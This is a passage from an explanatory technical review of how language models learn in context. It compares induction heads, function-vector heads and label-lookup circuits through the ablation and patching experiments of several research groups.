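A word that makes up one token in a thousand has about a 5% chance of having appeared by token 50 and a 39% chance by token 500. For a word that makes up one token in twenty, the chance is already 92% by token 50, so the longer text adds few new matches. Most of the growth in matches from token 50 to token 500 therefore comes from less common words. Real text repeats these words more than the formula implies, because a character's name may appear dozens of times in one story and never in most other documents.

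More text also gives the head more matches to draw on. If "Ada" has appeared five times, four of them followed by "Wrzosek", a head that attends equally to all five matches will mostly promote the surname. Olsson and colleagues compare this to a nearest-neighbour algorithm, which predicts from the most similar cases it has stored and improves as it stores more.

Opportunities to copy are common. In the training text that Şahin and colleagues used, which their models read in windows of 2,048 tokens, 31.7% of tokens completed a pair of adjacent tokens that had appeared earlier in the window. Copying doesn't always lower the loss much at these positions. A model can predict the second token of a common pair like "of the" fairly well without looking back. In other cases, several different tokens have followed the first token of the pair, and copying may pick the wrong one.

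After induction heads had formed, models got better at predicting "The Dursleys" in the opening of *Harry Potter* but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter". In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that helped to predict repeated names and the second "a small son" by attending to the earlier occurrence. Many induction heads match more than one token, which helps with the ending of "The Dursleys" because "Durs" is followed by "leys" there but by "ley" in "Mrs Dursley".

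At "Mrs Potter", the rule gave the wrong surname, and the model predicted the "D" of "Dursley" after "Mrs". A head that matches only the current token can't avoid such errors when a repeated word is followed by a different one, but a head that matches several tokens can avoid some of them if the words before the repeated one also differ.

Copying still lowers the loss on average, because a correct copy of a surprising word lowers it far more than a wrong copy raises it. Suppose the circuit always raises the copied token's probability to 0.9. If that probability started at one in 50,000 and the copy is right, the loss falls by 10.7 nats. If the copy is wrong, the other tokens share the remaining 0.1, so each becomes about ten times less likely and the loss rises by 2.3 nats. Copying therefore lowers the average loss if it is right more than about 18% of the time. For a token that started at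 0.1, the loss falls by 2.2 nats if the copy is right and rises by the same amount if it is wrong, so copying has to be right more than half the time.

This reasoning strongly supports the view that induction heads contribute to the token-loss difference, but it doesn't show how much. For two-layer models with only attention layers, Olsson and colleagues argue that there is no other good candidate to explain the difference. The cruder copying heads also exist in one-layer models, whose loss falls much less between early and late tokens. In larger models, many other mechanisms could contribute, so measuring the effect of induction heads requires experiments that remove them.

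### What literal copying cannot do

Literal copying can't supply an answer that isn't in the text, as in the earlier prompt of countries and capitals. In Şahin and colleagues' version, "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", "Athens" and "Beijing" each follow a colon, so copying after the final colon raises the probability of those two cities and not of "Cairo".

They call tasks of this kind abstractive, and tasks whose answer appears in the prompt extractive. Literal copying may fail on extractive tasks too. In one of their examples, "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:", the task is to repeat the first word of each list, so the answer is "pen". But the only token that has followed a colon so far is "foil", so the basic induction rule predicts "foil". The model has to work out which word to copy, and it can't do that by matching the current token.

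### Fuzzy matching

The literal rule is that after $A\,B$, a new $A$ predicts $B$. Olsson and colleagues proposed a fuzzy version, in which the text contains $A^*\,B^*$, and when a similar token $A$ appears, the head helps to predict a $B$ that is similar to $B^*$. The same circuit could do this, because a head in a deep model compares vectors that earlier layers have processed, and those layers may give a word and its translation nearly the same vector. The query would then match both. Scherlis found a little of this even in two-layer models, where the induction head's output also raised the scores of words similar in meaning to the one it attended to.

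Olsson's team looked for such behaviour in the 13-billion-parameter model and described two heads that also pass the tests for literal induction. They gave one of them the sentence "This is the largest temple that I've ever seen" in English, French and German. As the model read a translation, the head attended to the word in an earlier version that was due to be translated next, jumping back and forth where the word order differed. This head has a high prefix-matching score (0.85) but a low copying score (0.20, on a scale from −1 to 1). Its direct effect favoured the correct translation overall, but not for every word. The team guessed that later layers have to process its output further.

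The other head worked on an invented classification task. Each line contained two words and a number that depended on their categories:

| Words | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| month, animal | March snake | 0 |
| month, fruit | June grape | 1 |
| colour, animal | purple frog | 2 |
| colour, fruit | blue pear | 3 |

At each colon, where the model predicts the label, the head put about 65% of its attention on the correct positions, in earlier lines of the same category. If the categories are equally common, attention spread evenly over all the earlier labels would put 25% there. For "January bird", for example, the head attended mainly to "April fish" and not to "grey bird", which shares a word but has a different label. This setup is close to a few-shot task, and other researchers have since studied heads that match on class in more detail.

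The two heads support the hypothesis to different degrees. In the classification task, only the matching has to be fuzzy, because the correct digit already appears in an earlier line and the head can copy it unchanged. In translation, the model must also turn the word it finds into a different one. The same is true of the capitals example. A fuzzy match between Egypt and Greece would lead the head to "Athens", and some other part of the model would still have to supply "Cairo". The fuzzy rule does not explain how that happens.

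It is also unclear why the same heads both copy random tokens and match by meaning. Olsson and colleagues suggest that literal copying may be a special case of a more general algorithm, just as repeating an English sentence is a translation from English into English. Alternatively, a head may copy literally when it reads the tokens directly and match by meaning when it reads the output of earlier layers. Olsson and colleagues could not trace the computation in a model of that size to find out.

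They rated this evidence as showing only plausibility, because a few tasks can't establish what happens in general. They had also picked the heads as examples and ran no removal experiments on their large models. The 65% measures attention, so it doesn't show how many labels the model would still get right without that head.

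## What lets a model solve a task from labelled demonstrations?

To continue "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model has to infer that the task is to name capitals, and then recall the capital of Egypt. In 2023, two research groups independently found a way to separate these steps. As the model reads the demonstrations, it forms a vector that encodes the task, and later layers use this vector to produce the answer. When the researchers copied the vector into a run without demonstrations, the model often still performed the task.

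### Moving a task from one prompt to another

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) ran the simpler experiment in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. They gave a model demonstrations followed by a dummy query, as in "Greece → Athens, China → Beijing, Peru →", and saved the model's vector at the last arrow from an intermediate layer. Then they ran the model on a query alone, such as "Egypt →", and replaced the vector at the arrow with the saved one. The model formed the saved vector before it had seen "Egypt", and it had no demonstrations in the second run. So if it answers "Cairo", it got the task from the vector and the fact about Egypt from its training.

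Across 18 tasks and seven models, this procedure kept about 80 to 90% of normal few-shot accuracy. On the capitals task, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model answered 86% correctly with real demonstrations, 84% with the saved vector and 17% with neither. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model lost more accuracy, falling from 82% with demonstrations to 58% with the vector.

Hendel and colleagues also tested what happens when the vector conflicts with the demonstrations. They showed the model verbs with their past tenses, but inserted a vector saved from a prompt about "-ing" forms. The model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other pairs of conflicting tasks, it followed the inserted vector 77% and 78% of the time. This is good evidence that the model normally relies on such a vector, at least on simple tasks like these, where every answer was a single token. They say they don't explain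 how the model forms or uses the vector.

### The function-vector score

Hendel's vector is everything the model holds at one position, so we can't tell from it which attention heads supplied the task. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) developed a test for individual heads, which works as follows for the capitals task.

1. Run the model on many prompts that pair countries with their correct capitals, and record the head's output at the last token of each. Averaging these outputs over the prompts keeps what they have in common and mostly cancels what belongs to a particular country.
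2. Write new prompts with the answers shuffled, such as "Greece: Beijing, China: Athens, Egypt:". The model is now less likely to answer "Cairo".
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt again, but replace this one head's output with its average from the first step. Measure how much the probability of "Cairo" rises.

In symbols, let $P_t$ be the set of correct prompts for task $t$, and let $a(p)$ be the head's output on prompt $p$. If $\tilde p$ is a shuffled prompt with correct answer $y$, and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability the model gives to $y$, then

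$$\bar a^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a(p), \qquad S_{FV}(a \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y].$$

The head's function-vector score (FV score) is the average of $S_{FV}$ over many shuffled prompts and tasks. If the replacement raises the probability of "Cairo" from 0.20 to 0.25, the head scores 0.05 on that prompt. That score is close to the highest average that Todd and colleagues found for any head in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, so even the best heads restore only a little of the answer's probability on their own.

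The shuffled prompts still show the layout and the kind of answer, so supplying those adds little to a head's score. GPT-J answered 39% of shuffled prompts correctly without any help. The score mostly reflects information about how each input relates to its own answer, which shuffling removes.

Yin and Steinhardt used the same formula and counted the top 2% of a model's heads as FV heads. For their removal experiments, they scored the heads on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others, so that a head wouldn't look important just because they had selected it on the same task.

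FV heads and induction heads are hard to separate completely. On few-shot prompts, the top ten FV heads in GPT-J attend mostly to the answers in the demonstrations, as induction heads would. On repeated random tokens, however, only three of the ten had high prefix-matching scores (0.31, 0.49 and 0.56). In seven of Yin and Steinhardt's twelve models, no head ranked in the top 2% on both FV and induction scores, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15%. Yet in most models the FV heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on induction score, and the induction heads ranked similarly high on FV score. Disabling the top induction heads therefore also disables some heads with fairly high FV scores, so removal experiments need to control for the overlap.

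### What adding the vector does

Todd's team added up the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads. The resulting function vector for task $t$ is

$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t},$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of selected heads. It contains 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads, and 100 of the 5,120 in the largest Llama 2 model. To use the vector, they added it to the model's own vector at the last token of a prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

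They tested this on two kinds of prompt that give the model little help, one with shuffled answers and one with only a query. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including capitals. They used only queries that the model answers correctly after ten proper demonstrations, so 100% would mean that the vector fully replaces the demonstrations.

| Model | Shuffled answers | Shuffled, with vector | Query alone | Query alone, with vector |
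|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

With only the query as input, the vector worked better in GPT-J for capitals (83%) than for French translation (45%) or past tenses (20%). It also works in ordinary sentences. Given "When you think of Netherlands," GPT-J wrote about tulips, windmills and cheese, but with the capitals vector it wrote about Amsterdam. Across prompts with this opening, the vector raised the share of continuations that soon named the right capital from 7% to 72%.

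Making the right kind of word more likely, such as any capital city, explains part of the vector's effect on capitals but very little of its effect on antonyms. Converting the capitals vector directly into token probabilities gives Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid as the top tokens. To test how much this matters, Todd and colleagues built a substitute vector that promotes the same 100 top tokens but has no other link to the task. For capitals, the substitute reached 58% accuracy, compared with 83% for the real vector. For antonyms, it reached only 5%, compared with 48%.

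The vector also cannot be a fixed step from each word to its answer. If adding $v$ to the vector for "big" gave the vector for "small", adding $v$ again would have to give "big", the antonym of "small". Then $2v = 0$, so $v$ would do nothing. But a single antonym vector does work in both directions, so later layers must be doing something more complicated with it. This is also supported by the fact that the vector works best when added in the early or middle layers and has almost no effect in the late ones, where little computation remains to act on it.

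This suggests that the function vector specifies the relation, and later layers produce "Cairo" by combining that relation with what the model learned about Egypt during training. The experiments show that the vector triggers this recall, but they don't trace how the later layers carry it out.

### How separate demonstrations combine

An average over many prompts can't show how the demonstrations in one prompt produce a vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectured that the vector is a weighted sum of the demonstrations. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on pretrained models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families, using ten tasks, including capitals.

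For each prompt, they summed the outputs of the FV heads at the last token to get that prompt's own function vector, $v_{FV}$. They then ran the prompt again with the last token able to attend only to one demonstration and the query. Repeating this for each demonstration gave a set of partial vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$, and they fitted

$$v_{FV} \approx w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_n v_n.$$

The fit used the same weights for a whole batch of prompts, so it couldn't succeed by adjusting the weights to each prompt. In the main two-billion-parameter model, the weighted sum pointed in nearly the same direction as the real vector (mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925, where 1 is a perfect match). The fit explained at least 87.5% of the variance on average.

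Similar vectors can still have different effects, so Wang and colleagues also inserted the weighted sums into prompts without demonstrations. The sums recovered most of the accuracy that the real vectors gave. This result isn't trivial, even though attention heads always output weighted averages, because the attention weights depend on the whole prompt and hiding some demonstrations could have changed them completely. Each partial run also includes the query, which could make the vectors look alike, but fits to deliberately mismatched vectors did worse.

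Demonstrations don't always count equally. In a past-tense task, "let → let" fits both the past tense and plain copying, whereas "make → made" rules out copying. Wang and colleagues wrote prompts with ten demonstrations, three of which were unambiguous. When they prevented the demonstrations from exchanging information, those three received 32% of the FV heads' attention to demonstrations, about what an even split would give. In the intact model, where later demonstrations can draw on earlier ones, they received 61%.

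This exchange of information could improve the function vector by directing attention to better demonstrations, or by changing what the heads copy from each one. To separate the two, the team computed attention and content separately, each with or without the exchange. Let $F(q,v)$ be the accuracy that the resulting vector gives, where $q=1$ means that the attention comes from the intact model and $v=1$ that the content does. The contribution of attention is then its average benefit over both settings of the content:

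$$\phi_{\text{attention}} = \tfrac12\big[F(1,0)-F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[F(1,1)-F(0,1)\big].$$

For example, suppose accuracy is 40% with neither, 60% with only the attention, 45% with only the content and 70% with both. Attention then contributes 22.5 of the 30 points gained, and content contributes 7.5. In the real experiments, attention's contribution was usually larger and more consistently positive. Changes in content helped on some tasks and hurt on others, and the team couldn't explain why.

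In this account, few-shot learning resembles pooling evidence. Each demonstration contributes a vector for the task it appears to show, and clearer demonstrations get more weight. However, the tasks were all short mappings from one item to another, and the method only covers what passes through heads with high FV scores.

### When the labels mean nothing outside the prompt

A function vector for capitals works because the model learned many capitals during training. If a prompt instead labels complaints "bar" and compliments "foo", later layers can't retrieve the link between "foo" and compliments, because the model never learned it in training. Function vectors are less dependable on such tasks even with ordinary labels. Sentiment classification was one of the few tasks on which Todd's vector had little effect in GPT-J.

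Gao and Gao traced how three fairly small models (Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-4B, where the last number gives the billions of parameters) handle labels like these. They found that the models use the label tokens in the prompt as a lookup table. Here is an invented prompt, with what the model stores at each label:

| Demonstration | Stored class of the sentence | Stored label |
|---|---|---|
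| The train was late again → bar | complaint | bar |
| What a lovely garden → foo | compliment | foo |
| Nobody answered the phone → bar | complaint | bar |
| The cake was perfect → foo | compliment | foo |

If the query is "My room smelled of smoke →", the model classifies it as a complaint, finds the labels stored with complaints and copies "bar".

About twenty heads in the middle layers attend from each label token back to its sentence and add the sentence's class to the vector at the label token. Other heads work out the query's class at the end of the prompt. In Qwen, two of these heads account for 40% of the effect of switching to a query of the other class. About ninety heads in the upper layers then compare the query's class with the stored classes and copy the labels whose classes match.

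Gao and Gao changed the class and the label one at a time to check that they play different parts in attention. They first swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt, which reverses the right answer. They then ran the original prompt with the values at its label tokens in layers 21 to 29 replaced by those from the swapped prompt. In Qwen, this reproduced 86% of the change in the answer. In another test, they kept the labels and replaced one sentence with a sentence of the other class. The margin between the correct label and its rival fell by 2.87 nats. Using another sentence of the same class had almost no effect (0.08 nats), so the drop came from the change of class rather than the change of wording. Inserting only the changed keys at the label tokens accounted for 2.35 of the 2.87 nats. Heads therefore attend to a label based on the class in its key and copy the label's identity from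 its value.

No single reading head is essential. Disabling twenty of them together lowered Qwen's margin by 0.74 nats on prompts where the intact model's margin was about 0.7 nats. Disabling twenty random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. Gao and Gao argue that the model needs many reading heads because each has a weak output. No head directly added more than 0.2 nats to the margin.

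### The gate and the label-suppressing heads

A model that copied a label after every arrow would often be wrong, because most text contains no demonstrations. In these models, the lookup turns on in response to a signal that some label has already repeated. Qwen gave the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60 to 80% with two, and 96% with six.

The gate works through the first token of the prompt. Like induction heads that find no match, the reading heads attend mostly to that token when they have nothing to look up. Suppose a prompt has $N$ labels, of which $n$ match the query's class. If the match between the head's query and a matching label's key has strength $L$, the first token has strength $L_0$, the other labels have strength zero, and the rest of the prompt adds an amount $r$, then the share of attention on the matching labels is

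$$s = \frac{n\,e^{L}}{n\,e^{L} + (N-n) + r + e^{L_0}}.$$

With four labels, two of them matching, and $L = 2$, $L_0 = 4$ and $r = 0$, the matching labels get 21% of the attention. When Gao and Gao added the gate signal to prompts without repeated labels, one reading head's $L_0$ fell by 3.25 nats relative to $L$. A drop of that size would raise the matching labels' share in this example to 78%.

With constants fitted to each head, the formula described most reading heads well on prompts with twelve demonstrations, but it failed on longer prompts. At eighteen demonstrations it predicted too much attention for more than 90% of heads, because adding matching labels mostly spread a fixed amount of attention over more labels.

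Gao and Gao also trained very small transformers on a similar task to see when a gate develops. A gate appeared when they made the answer unpredictable in prompts without repeated labels, so that repetition was the only sign that a lookup would help, but not when looking up the label was always right. This fits the idea that pretrained models have a gate because copying a label is often a mistake in ordinary text, though the test used only toy models.

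The last component of the circuit is a set of heads that suppress the most recent label. They are needed because the reading heads are biased towards recent demonstrations, by 0.5 to 0.85 nats for the last label over the first. The suppressing heads roughly cancel this bias, so the order of the demonstrations matters less.

### How far the circuit extends

The lookup appeared in all three models, but the gate was much weaker in Llama, which produced a label on 67% of the prompts without repeated labels, compared with 10% in Qwen. In Llama, the sixteen heads with the highest induction scores, a standard measure for identifying induction heads, weakened the lookup. They kept the reading heads' attention on the first token, and disabling them raised the margin by about one nat.

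To check whether they had found all the heads that matter, Gao and Gao kept the heads they had named and replaced the output of every other head at the last token. A set of 79 heads preserved about 60% of Qwen's margin. After further searches they had 189 heads, about a sixth of the model's total, and with these alone the margin was higher than in the intact model. Random sets of the same size preserved none of the margin. This is strong evidence that the 189 heads are sufficient for the last step. The test left earlier tokens unchanged, so it doesn't cover how the model stores the classes at the label tokens.

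The heads that detect repeated labels supply only about half of the gate signal in Qwen, and the source of the other half is unknown. The circuit depends on the model already representing the class. The models never learned to label words by their third letter or by whether a count was odd or even, no matter how many demonstrations the prompt contained. When Gao and Gao wrote the missing class into the vectors by hand, accuracy on such prompts rose from 50% to 71%.

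When the labels were the natural words for the classes, such as "animal" and "food", about half of the margin followed the demonstrations and the other half followed what the words mean. The half that followed meaning came mostly from outside the circuit. This resembles the earlier contrast between learning a task and recognising one, and suggests that a single prompt can involve both. Gao and Gao limit their claims to two-class labelling of short sentences with at most twelve demonstrations, and don't cover instructions or longer tasks.

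### Is the lookup a function vector by another name?

Gao and Gao describe the vector that encodes the query's class as the same kind of object as a function vector, because a few heads write it at the end of the prompt and later heads use it. The comparison seems loose, since a function vector for capitals stays the same whether the query is Egypt or Peru, while the class vector in the lookup circuit has to differ between a complaint and a compliment.

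The standard FV score may also miss heads that carry mappings for arbitrary labels. If "foo" means a compliment in half of the prompts and a complaint in the other half, averaging a head's output over all the prompts will cancel the mapping it carried in each one. To avoid this, an experimenter would have to keep the labels fixed across prompts or take the vector from a single prompt, as Wang and colleagues did.

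The two kinds of head also seem to weight demonstrations differently. In Wang and colleagues' ambiguous tasks, the FV heads gave more weight to demonstrations that made the task clear, while Gao and Gao's reading heads give more weight to demonstrations of the same class as the query. Weighting by class would help little with capitals, since no other country has Cairo as its capital.

Few-shot tasks therefore don't all share one mechanism. Recalling a capital, for example, uses different computations from looking up an invented label. Gao and Gao call their reading heads "in effect, induction heads keyed on a class", but a test on random tokens could easily miss such heads because random tokens have no classes. So the disagreement over whether induction heads drive few-shot learning is partly about how broadly to define "induction head".

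## What happens to each measure when one kind of head is removed?

If induction heads produce in-context learning, disabling them should remove the ability. The first experiments to test this measured only the token-loss difference, and the next ones measured only few-shot task performance.

### Small models, one head at a time

Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations on models with one to six layers. Some had only attention layers, and others also had feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. In each ablation, they set one head's output to zero and measured the loss on 10,000 texts, then restored the head before moving on to the next. They repeated this at many points in training.

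The method used to disable a head removed its effect on what later heads output but kept its effect on where those heads attend. The previous-token head contributes to copying by influencing where the induction head attends. Disabling the previous-token head this way leaves that contribution in place, so the copying is attributed to the induction head alone.

Once induction heads formed in the attention-only models, they accounted for almost all of the token-loss difference until the end of training. This is strong evidence that they are the main mechanism, because the output scores of such a model are (apart from a rescaling) a sum with one term per head, plus a term that depends only on the current token. Disabling a head removes its term. In a model with feed-forward layers, the heads' contributions don't simply add. A feed-forward layer might need input from only one of two heads, so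 disabling either one alone changes nothing. Olsson and colleagues call the evidence for these models only suggestive.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" includes no ablations of its larger models. A larger model has more heads to test, and each test takes more compute. The paper estimates that the compute needed to ablate every head grows as $N^{1.33}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, so a model a thousand times larger would need about ten thousand times as much.

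### Few-shot tasks without induction heads

Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, removed heads from OPT-66B, which has 4,608 of them. They estimated how much each head mattered for 14 tasks and removed the least important heads first. With five demonstrations, the intact model averaged 59% accuracy, compared with 57% after losing 60% of its heads and 53% after losing 70%. The heads that mattered overlapped to varying degrees with those that scored high on prefix matching and copying. This overlap suggests that induction heads may contribute to few-shot performance, but the team did not test this by removing them as a group.

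Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, removed induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked heads by prefix-matching score and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with their averages. For comparison, they did the same to random heads from the same layers.

In one task, the model had to label a four-letter sequence "Foo" if it repeated a pair, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if it was random. In another, "Foo" meant a fruit followed by an animal, and "Bar" meant a piece of furniture followed by a profession. The table shows percentage accuracy with ten demonstrations. Guessing would give 50%.

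| Task and model | Intact | 1% induction | 1% random | 3% induction | 3% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, Llama | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Letters, InternLM | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| Word pairs, Llama | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Word pairs, InternLM | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

Disabling ten of Llama's 1,024 heads lowered its accuracy on the letter task by 32 points. The scorer compared only the two permitted labels, so the drop can't be due to the model answering with some other word.

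Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten demonstrations improved accuracy over none on ordinary classification tasks. When the task was to judge whether a sentence is subjective, disabling the 1% of Llama's heads that most resembled induction heads reduced this gain by 64%, compared with 12% for the same number of randomly chosen heads. On nearly all the classification tasks, disabling induction heads lowered accuracy more with demonstrations than without them. This suggests that induction heads help the model use demonstrations, and that disabling them did not just make the model worse overall.

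A further test on the letter and word tasks left the heads running but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. With 1% of heads blocked, accuracy fell about as much as when the same heads were disabled completely. This supports the idea that the heads work by a fuzzy kind of prefix matching. However, the blocked tokens included the labels in the demonstrations, which FV heads also attend to. If some of the blocked heads were also FV heads, the block would have interfered with both functions.

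Crosbie and Shutova did not check how many of the heads they disabled were also FV heads. Yang and colleagues nonetheless cite the experiment among those that confirm the importance of induction heads in larger models.

### Why the overlap matters

Yin and Steinhardt tested how disabling each kind of head affects both measures. They used seven Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters), four GPT-2 models (117 million to 1.6 billion) and Llama 2 with 7 billion. In each model, they disabled between 1% and 20% of the heads, chosen by induction score, by FV score or at random.

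They used mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average output on the task prompts. Setting the output to zero can give later layers an input unlike any they received in training, so the resulting errors may be poor evidence of the head's normal role. The findings still held when they used zeros or another head's output as the replacement.

The first round of experiments did not account for the overlap between FV heads and induction heads. Disabling FV heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than disabling induction heads, especially in larger models. But disabling induction heads still lowered accuracy more than disabling random heads, in line with Crosbie and Shutova's results. As the share of disabled heads grew, the effects of disabling FV heads and induction heads converged.

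The convergence could simply mean that the experimenters were increasingly disabling the same heads. FV heads tend to rank around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score, so in a model with 1,000 heads, a typical FV head has only 50 to 100 heads above it. Disabling the top 10% of induction heads therefore also disables many of the 20 FV heads.

In the second round, Yin and Steinhardt introduced ablation with exclusion. When disabling induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% by FV score and took the next head in the induction ranking instead. When disabling FV heads, they skipped the top 2% of induction heads. The number of disabled heads stayed the same.

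When heads that were both induction heads and FV heads were left intact, disabling the other induction heads in models above a billion parameters harmed few-shot accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling the other FV heads still did a lot of harm. Yin and Steinhardt infer that most of the damage from disabling induction heads in the first round came from the heads that were both types.

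Exclusion separates the two kinds of head only partly, because a head that ranks just below the top 2% on both scores can still be disabled in either experiment. This overlap is reassuring for the induction result, since accuracy hardly fell even though the disabled heads probably included some with fairly high FV scores. It leaves some doubt about the FV result, where part of the drop could come from heads that also do some induction. But disabling the heads with the highest induction scores did little harm, so it would be surprising if weaker induction heads explained most of the drop.

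### The two measures in models of different sizes

On the token-loss difference, the order reversed in all but the smallest models. The table summarises the results with exclusion.

| Model size | Few-shot accuracy | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest models | At 70 million parameters, both kinds have similar effects | Below 160 million, neither kind matters much more than random heads |
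| Above 345 million | FV heads matter more | Induction heads matter more |
| As size increases | The lead of FV heads grows | The lead of induction heads shrinks |

Yin and Steinhardt conclude, in the version published at ICML 2025, that FV heads primarily drive few-shot learning, especially in larger models. The two trends in the last row mean that induction heads become less important relative to FV heads on both measures as models grow. But induction heads still mattered more than FV heads for the token-loss difference in the larger models.

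The result for the smallest models is puzzling, because Olsson and colleagues had traced nearly all of the token-loss difference in their small attention-only models to induction heads. Unlike those models, the smallest Pythia model has feed-forward layers, which may contribute to the token-loss difference or compensate for a disabled head. It also has only 48 heads, so the "top 2%" is a single head, and disabling a few random heads may disturb the model considerably. It is unclear which of these differences matters most.

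Yin and Steinhardt found no clear relation between FV scores and model size, so stronger FV heads don't seem to explain why these heads matter more in larger models. The Pythia models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters had the highest scores, while Llama 2, the largest model in the study, had very low scores. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the size of each head's output may partly explain this, since the two Pythia models have heads with 256 and 128 dimensions, while other models of similar size have heads with 64 to 80. Induction scores also varied little with model size.

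So the trend in the ablations isn't simply a trend in the scores. A head's FV score measures how much that head alone can restore on a shuffled prompt, while the ablation measures how much the model loses when many such heads are removed together. The two could change differently with model size. The trend comes from twelve models in three families, all far smaller than the largest in use today, so we can't assume it continues in larger ones.

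### A standard, a grown and a looped model

Kapl and colleagues repeated the ablations with exclusion on three models of their own. The standard model has 36 layers, each with its own weights from the start of training. The other two reuse layers in different ways.

The grown model began with four layers. At eight points during training, the team copied its middle four layers and inserted the copies after the originals, bringing the total to 36. Each copy started with the same weights as its original and then trained independently.

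The looped model has 28 distinct layers. It runs the first ten once, the next eight twice and the last ten once, so the text also passes through 36 layers. Because the middle eight layers use the same weights in both passes, it has about 2.45 billion parameters, compared with about three billion in the other two.

Each layer has 16 heads, so each model has 576, counting a head in the loop once per pass. Kapl and colleagues disabled heads separately in each pass, since a head may do different things the second time. They trained all three models on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order.

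They used 19 few-shot tasks with ten demonstrations each, including translation, naming a person's occupation and capitalising the first letter of a word. They scored answers by their overlap with the correct words, so partly correct answers received some credit.

In all three models, disabling FV heads lowered the few-shot score more than disabling induction heads did, while the token-loss difference fell more when induction heads were disabled. When the team disabled a larger share of the induction heads, both measures fell more in the grown and looped models than in the standard model. How a model gets its depth may therefore affect how much it relies on induction heads, but each model was trained only once, so some of the difference could be chance.

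This replication is useful because another team found the same reversal in new models trained on different data. But the team followed Yin and Steinhardt's procedure closely, so any bias in how it selects heads would affect both studies.

The few-shot test may also underestimate induction heads because of where the team intervened. They replaced the heads' outputs only at the last token of the prompt and while the model wrote its answer, so the heads still worked normally while the model read the demonstrations. In the token-loss test, they replaced the outputs at every position. If an induction head helps a model process the demonstrations, for example by carrying information from one to the next, the few-shot test would miss that contribution. The test is less likely to miss what FV heads contribute, because their score is based on what they do at the last token.

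### Late tokens and the difference between positions

In Kapl and colleagues' models, the damage from removing induction heads kept growing further into the text after the damage from removing FV heads had levelled off. Removing induction heads eventually did more damage in the grown and looped models, but in the standard model, removing FV heads was still more harmful late in the 4,096-token texts.

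So in the standard model, induction heads mattered more for the token-loss difference, but FV heads mattered more for predicting late tokens. To see how both can be true, let $\delta(i)$ be the extra loss at position $i$ after an ablation. The token-loss difference then changes by

$$\Delta_{\text{ablated}} - \Delta_{\text{intact}} = \delta(50) - \delta(500).$$

Here is an example with invented numbers, in nats.

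| Disabled heads | Extra loss at token 50 | Extra loss at token 500 | Change in token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FV heads | 0.30 | 0.33 | −0.03 |
| Induction heads | 0.05 | 0.17 | −0.12 |

Disabling induction heads lowers the token-loss difference four times as much as disabling FV heads does, but disabling FV heads raises the loss at token 500 about twice as much. The token-loss difference therefore identifies the heads that contribute more at late positions than at early ones, which aren't necessarily the heads that contribute most to predictions at late positions.

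A constant extra loss also doesn't mean that FV heads don't use context. They might help the model recognise a document's topic or style from its first few dozen tokens, which might improve predictions about equally at tokens 50 and 500. Or they might help with predictions that depend very little on context. Both would produce a flat curve, so we can't distinguish between them from this experiment. Shuffling or replacing the earlier text could help, because a head that uses context should be less useful when the context is uninformative.

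### Is the comparison fair to induction heads?

Researchers rank FV heads by how much they improve a model's answers on few-shot tasks, but rank induction heads by where they attend in a string of random tokens, whether or not this attention improves any prediction. So it would make sense if the first method were better at finding the heads that matter for few-shot tasks.

Yin and Steinhardt, like Kapl and colleagues, partly addressed this by selecting FV heads on different tasks from those they used to measure performance. However, most of the tasks came from one collection, which includes closely related tasks such as translation from English into French, German and Spanish, so a random split can put similar tasks in both groups.

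Even with completely unrelated tasks, induction heads would still be ranked by their attention pattern and the other heads by their effect on answers. A fairer comparison would also rank induction heads by their effect, such as how much each one raises the probability of the correct token in a repeated random sequence. This could change the ranking, because Şahin and colleagues found that some heads with high prefix-matching scores lower that probability.

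But disabling the heads chosen by the attention-based ranking has a large effect on the token-loss difference, so the ranking does select heads that matter. The unequal selection methods could exaggerate the lead of FV heads on few-shot tasks, but they don't easily explain why FV heads have the smaller effect on the token-loss difference.

Exclusion may also spare the most capable induction heads. A head that copies random tokens may also match words by meaning, as in the examples that Olsson and colleagues found in a large model. If such a head helps with many few-shot tasks, it may get a high FV score. The experimenter would then leave it in place when disabling induction heads, and would test only the induction heads that had already shown little effect on few-shot tasks.

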